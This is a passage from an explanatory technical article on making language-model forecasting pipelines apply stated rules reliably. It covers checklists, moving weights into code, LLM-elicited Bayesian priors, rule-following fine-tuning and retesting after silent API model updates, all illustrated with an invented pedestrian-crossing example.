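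Researchers tested a system with a checklist in the prompt and a revision step on 1,899 tasks. To pass a task, a model had to meet all of its 5 to 20 criteria. The pass rate rose from 15.4% to 21.4% for Kimi K2.5, by 5.1 points for GLM-5 and by 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. The smallest model gained 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. For Kimi, removing the checklist lowered the pass rate by 3.07 points, while removing the revision step lowered it by 1.28. The system used about three times as many tokens as ordinary prompting.

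Nearly four-fifths of the tasks still failed, and none of the tasks required a probability, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about forecasting. But the checklist was the most useful part, and a developer can write one by hand in a few minutes for a prompt with four rules.

### Moving the arithmetic and the weights out of the model

If a model identifies that the age and rain rules both apply but then reports 45%, better wording may not help. The developer can ask it only to list the rules that apply, then have code multiply the odds and store the correct 33.3%. Running code also fixed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in the protein experiments described earlier.

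The same change fixes wrong weights. The new invented model gave an unlit night a weight of −0.10 instead of −0.51. Adding the missing −0.41 to its forecasts would work only until the model or the prompt changed. A more reliable fix is to have the model report that the night is unlit and apply the −0.51 with a formula. JudgeProfile's reweighting similarly kept the models' judgments of the answers and replaced the weights.

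The model then only has to read the records, which is much easier to test. The tester can label the age, weather, lighting and company in 200 records by hand and count the model's mistakes. Mistakes about age still matter, because if the model fails to recognize one older pedestrian in ten as older, the average age effect among older pedestrians shrinks from −0.69 to about −0.62.

In the invented pipeline described so far, the records already contain all four facts as fields, so a few lines of code could apply the rules without a language model. The model is useful only if the observer also writes free text, such as "leaning forward, looking left", or if the facts have to come from a photograph.

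### Turning an expert's words into a distribution

A formula with fixed weights applies the expert's rule exactly, even when the rule is wrong. A statistical model can instead use the rule as a starting point and revise it as outcomes arrive. To do this, it needs both the expert's expectation and a measure of how confident the expert is in it.

*LLM-Prior* uses a language model to translate words into numbers. Its main example uses the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two numbers, a and b. The distribution's average is a/(a+b). If the probability is that of a coin landing heads, each head adds one to a and each tail adds one to b, so the larger a+b is, the more new data it takes to move the distribution.

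Gemini 2.5 was prompted to act as an expert statistician and return only the two parameters of a Beta distribution. When the speaker was "very certain" that a coin was not fair and described it as "strongly biased towards heads", the model returned Beta(18, 2), which has an average probability of heads of 90%. After eight heads and two tails, the textbook update gives Beta(26, 4), which lowers the average to 86.7%. When the speaker had no information, the model returned Beta(1, 1), under which every probability of heads is equally likely.

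These are sensible answers, but they contain assumptions that the speaker never stated. The speaker said that the coin "lands heads most of the time", which could mean 70%, but Beta(18, 2) gives only about a 1% chance that the true figure is 70% or lower. The test covered only a few invented beliefs and did not check the resulting predictions against real outcomes. Repeated calls also returned slightly different numbers, so the developer should store one answer, show it to the expert and keep it fixed.

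Asking the expert for numbers avoids much of this guesswork. If the invented expert's range of 18 to 31 crossings per 100 older pedestrians is a 95% interval, it is roughly equivalent to a Beta(42.5, 127.5) prior, which has the weight of 170 observed pedestrians. The model gave "very certain" the weight of only 20 coin tosses. New data could therefore outweigh a prior based on the expert's words alone far sooner than the expert intended.

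In another example, two experts disagreed. One weakly suspected a bias towards heads and the other a bias towards tails, and the model returned Beta(1.6, 1.4) and Beta(1.5, 2.0). *LLM-Prior* averages the corresponding parameters to get Beta(1.55, 1.70). It describes the result as slightly more uncertain than either original, but the result's spread lies between theirs. Averaging is useful because two experts who agree produce no more confidence than one, which is appropriate if both learned from the same studies.

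### Priors for a regression

With several factors, the statistical model is usually a regression, and each coefficient needs its own prior. Under the invented age rule, the prior for the age coefficient would have a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.18.

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asks a language model for a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient in a regression. It repeats the request with 100 wordings of the task and combines the answers into one prior, which is then updated with real data. The paper tests this method on a private dataset of urinary tract infections in people living with dementia, with 371 labelled days from 78 people. The regression with the elicited prior reached the same peak accuracy as one with an uninformative prior, but 220 days earlier in the study.

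Experts can add knowledge to a prompt in ordinary sentences. When the prompt said that people with an infection wake more at night, use the bathroom more and tend to have had earlier infections, all three coefficients moved in the stated direction. Accuracy improved only slightly because GPT-3.5-turbo's priors already reflected these relationships.

Capstick and colleagues also compared the coefficients the model stated with those it used. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict cases directly, without worked examples, and fitted a linear equation to its predictions. The recovered coefficients differed from the stated ones on all five real datasets and were often close to zero. The stated coefficients contained information about infections that the regression used but the model's direct predictions did not. GPT-3.5-turbo is now very old, so newer models may show a smaller gap.

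*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) reports a much tougher test than that of Capstick and colleagues, who compared their priors with a standard uninformative one. It compares the language model's prior with the best of several conventional methods that adapt to the data. On 18 regression problems with 20 training cases each, the language model's prior reduced the error on six by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used synthetic data that did not match its description.

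Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly the same across repeated requests, paraphrases and two companies' models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each factor alone, while a regression needs its effect with the other factors held fixed. The raw yielding rates for parking lots in the traffic data had the same problem. The models' stated uncertainty was also unreliable, since their 95% intervals contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients.

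The models drew these priors from their training, so the results do not show that an expert's numbers would do as badly. But an expert can make the same mistake about overlapping factors, and Zou and Liu's remedies would work for either source. One is to let the data determine how close the estimates stay to the prior. In a test with randomly chosen coefficients, this reduced the harm from a wrong prior to about a quarter. Another is a mixture, which combines the prior with a much vaguer one and gives more weight to whichever predicted the data better. Across 40 tests, the mixture's error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best option.

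The table shows a mixture applied to older pedestrians at a new crossing in the invented pipeline. The mixture starts with 90% of its weight on the expert's prior and 10% on Beta(1, 1).

| Older pedestrians observed so far | Prediction from the expert's prior | Prediction from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| 13 of 40 crossed | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| 24 of 40 crossed | 31.7% | 59.3% |

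The last row could describe the crossing beside the retirement home. Under the expert's prior, 24 crossings in 40 is so improbable that the mixture now gives that prior almost no weight, whereas the unmixed prior still predicts about 32%. When there are no data and the expert is right, the mixture is 2.5 points less accurate.

Neither remedy detects prejudice. Zou and Liu point out that a prior with the same bias as the data will look trustworthy, and they advise against using a model's prior for a coefficient that affects fairness unless someone who knows the field has reviewed it. Their advice certainly applies to a coefficient for age.

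### A prior worth four answers

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) uses about the simplest version of this method to predict whether a particular AI system will answer each question in a test correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 first estimates the system's overall accuracy, mainly from its name, and the estimate is then updated using graded answers.

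They measure success with the Brier score, the mean squared error used earlier to score forecasts. It averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

The system first moves Claude's estimate a quarter of the way towards 50%. It then counts the result as four answers:

prediction = (correct answers so far + 4 × adjusted estimate) / (answers so far + 4)

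If Claude estimates 80%, the adjusted figure is 72.5%. If the system then gets one of its first three answers right, the prediction is (1 + 2.9)/7, or 55.7%. After 11 correct answers out of 31, the prediction is 39.7%, close to the observed rate of 35.5%.

In simulations, the prior cut the Brier score for predictions made before any graded answers from 0.250, the score for always answering 50%, to 0.221. In trial runs on hidden tests, this score was 0.199, and the prior improved 33 of 39 cases. Its effect faded after about seven graded answers. On eight other tests not used in development, the prior made no measurable difference to the overall score, which also covers predictions made after up to 31 answers. Claude's estimates were little better than release dates at ranking systems on tests published after its training ended.

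A model-supplied prior is most useful when there are no outcomes yet and the case resembles something in the model's training. The formula shows that this prior counts as four answers, whereas the instruction "take the prior into account" doesn't show how much it counts.

### What a formula leaves out

If the observer writes that the 71-year-old is waving to a friend across the road, a four-rule formula can't use that detail, but a language model would probably raise the forecast.

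A formula also misses interactions that nobody anticipated. For an older pedestrian in a group, the invented rules multiply the odds by 0.5 and 1.4, which gives 31.8%. But if the others are impatient teenagers who set off together, the age rule may hardly matter. A statistician can add a term for this interaction, but only after someone has thought of it and collected enough cases.

The checklist system of Qi and colleagues had a similar drawback. On discovery and simulation tasks, which were the most open-ended, it scored below ordinary prompting with all four models. Qwen3-Next-80B's score fell from 10.6% to 4.5%. Qi and colleagues found that the checklist produced tidy but narrow answers on these tasks.

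A reasonable compromise is to let the formula make the forecast and let the model adjust it slightly for anything the rules don't cover. With a limit of 0.4 in log-odds, the model could move a forecast of 25% only to between about 18% and 33%, whether it was responding to a friend across the road or a red coat. The developer can then compare the Brier scores of past forecasts with and without the adjustments, and drop the adjustments if they don't improve the scores.

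### Fine-tuning a model to follow rules

In some pipelines, the model has to apply the rules itself, for example because they change daily and are written in prose. If it keeps following what it learned in training instead, more training may help, provided the examples can't be answered correctly without the rules.

In *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model that scores possible actions instead of writing text. The model processes the actions separately from the situation and its rules, which saves time because it can reuse the results. This made it much worse at choosing the action a rule required. With 17 possible actions, its accuracy was 24%, compared with 100% for a version that processed the actions, situation and rules together.

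They then trained the model on pairs of situations that differed in one condition. In one pair, the policy is to release a payment unless the request is past the deadline, in which case the model should deny the request. One request is within the deadline and the other is past it. The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly, so always choosing the same action scores zero. On 150 new pairs, the score rose from 30% to 98.7%. Similar further training on unrelated material left the score at 29%.

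However, every pair changed the facts and kept the rule the same. A model that had only learned to deny late requests would do equally well without reading the policy. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge this but had not run the reversed-rule test described earlier, which would settle the question by keeping the facts fixed and changing only the rule. A developer should not rely on this kind of training without running that test.

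The training also did not improve accuracy on 36 short questions about real rules in insurance, policies and contracts. Accuracy was 50% before and after training, while the version that read everything together scored 86%. Replacing some of the artificial examples with real privacy policies cut accuracy on contract questions from 87.0% to 77.7%, but this comparison can't separate the effect of adding the policies from that of removing the examples.

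For the crossing pipeline, the training pairs should keep the record the same and vary the rule. For example, the same 71-year-old would appear with multipliers of 0.35, 0.65 and 2, and the correct answer would change each time. The test should use factors and multipliers absent from the training.

The answers used for training also matter. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer. One version, trained on the recommendations of a program that applied Bayes' rule, including its mistaken ones, matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time. Another, trained on the flights the user actually preferred, matched them 69% of the time. The original model did little better than guessing among three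 flights.

This suggests training the crossing model on the probabilities that the rules imply, not on whether each pedestrian crossed. Training on outcomes would also teach it how pedestrians behave on one particular street, which would strengthen the built-in expectation that the developer wants the rules to override. But if the developer can already calculate the right probability for every training example, code can probably do the same for the real cases. Fine-tuning therefore makes sense mainly when the real rules are too varied to write as code.

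### Retesting after a change

A pass applies only to the model, prompt and population tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of tests and rerunning it whenever the model version, the prompt template or the supporting documents change. A pipeline moved to another town also needs new records with outcomes from that town, because the age rule may not fit the people there even if the model applies it as well as before.

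The developer may not know that the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an online service. Five documented model names that let a developer request one fixed version, and two published which version each general name currently pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify which model was answering. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

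Faults can also change the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, with no announced update. They suspect a hidden change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference may have been chance.

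Suppose the invented pipeline passes in March, and the developer reruns the same records in July with the same prompt and model name:

| | March | July |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between older and younger pedestrians | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| 95% interval | −0.76 to −0.56 | −0.35 to −0.15 |
| Typical forecast for an older pedestrian | 25.6% | 34.2% |
| Stored label | Will not cross | Will not cross |
| Acceptable range of −0.41 to −1.10 | Pass | Fail |

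The pipeline still runs, and if it reports only labels, its accuracy hasn't changed either. *RADE* (2026) proposes tracking the share of test requests whose outcome changes between versions. That share would be zero for these labels, and *RADE* warns that the measure misses changes that leave the type of outcome the same. The retest therefore has to compare the rule effects in log-odds.

A cheap check can signal when to rerun the full test, which would be expensive to run every day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities of the first token of its reply. Doing this every hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 services for over four months and detected changes at several providers, including nine across the 14 services they tracked at Fireworks. The method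 needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large gateway returned them. The later method of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model can change which one is more likely.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may have nothing to do with age. If the full test has a 5% false-alarm rate, twelve monthly reruns have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The developer should therefore repeat a failed test on new records before changing the prompt.

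If the July result holds up, the developer can return to the March version where the provider still offers it, or start again with the repairs at the top of the table. An update can do less damage when code applies the weights, because the new model might misread someone's age but can't change how much the rule adjusts the odds for a given age.
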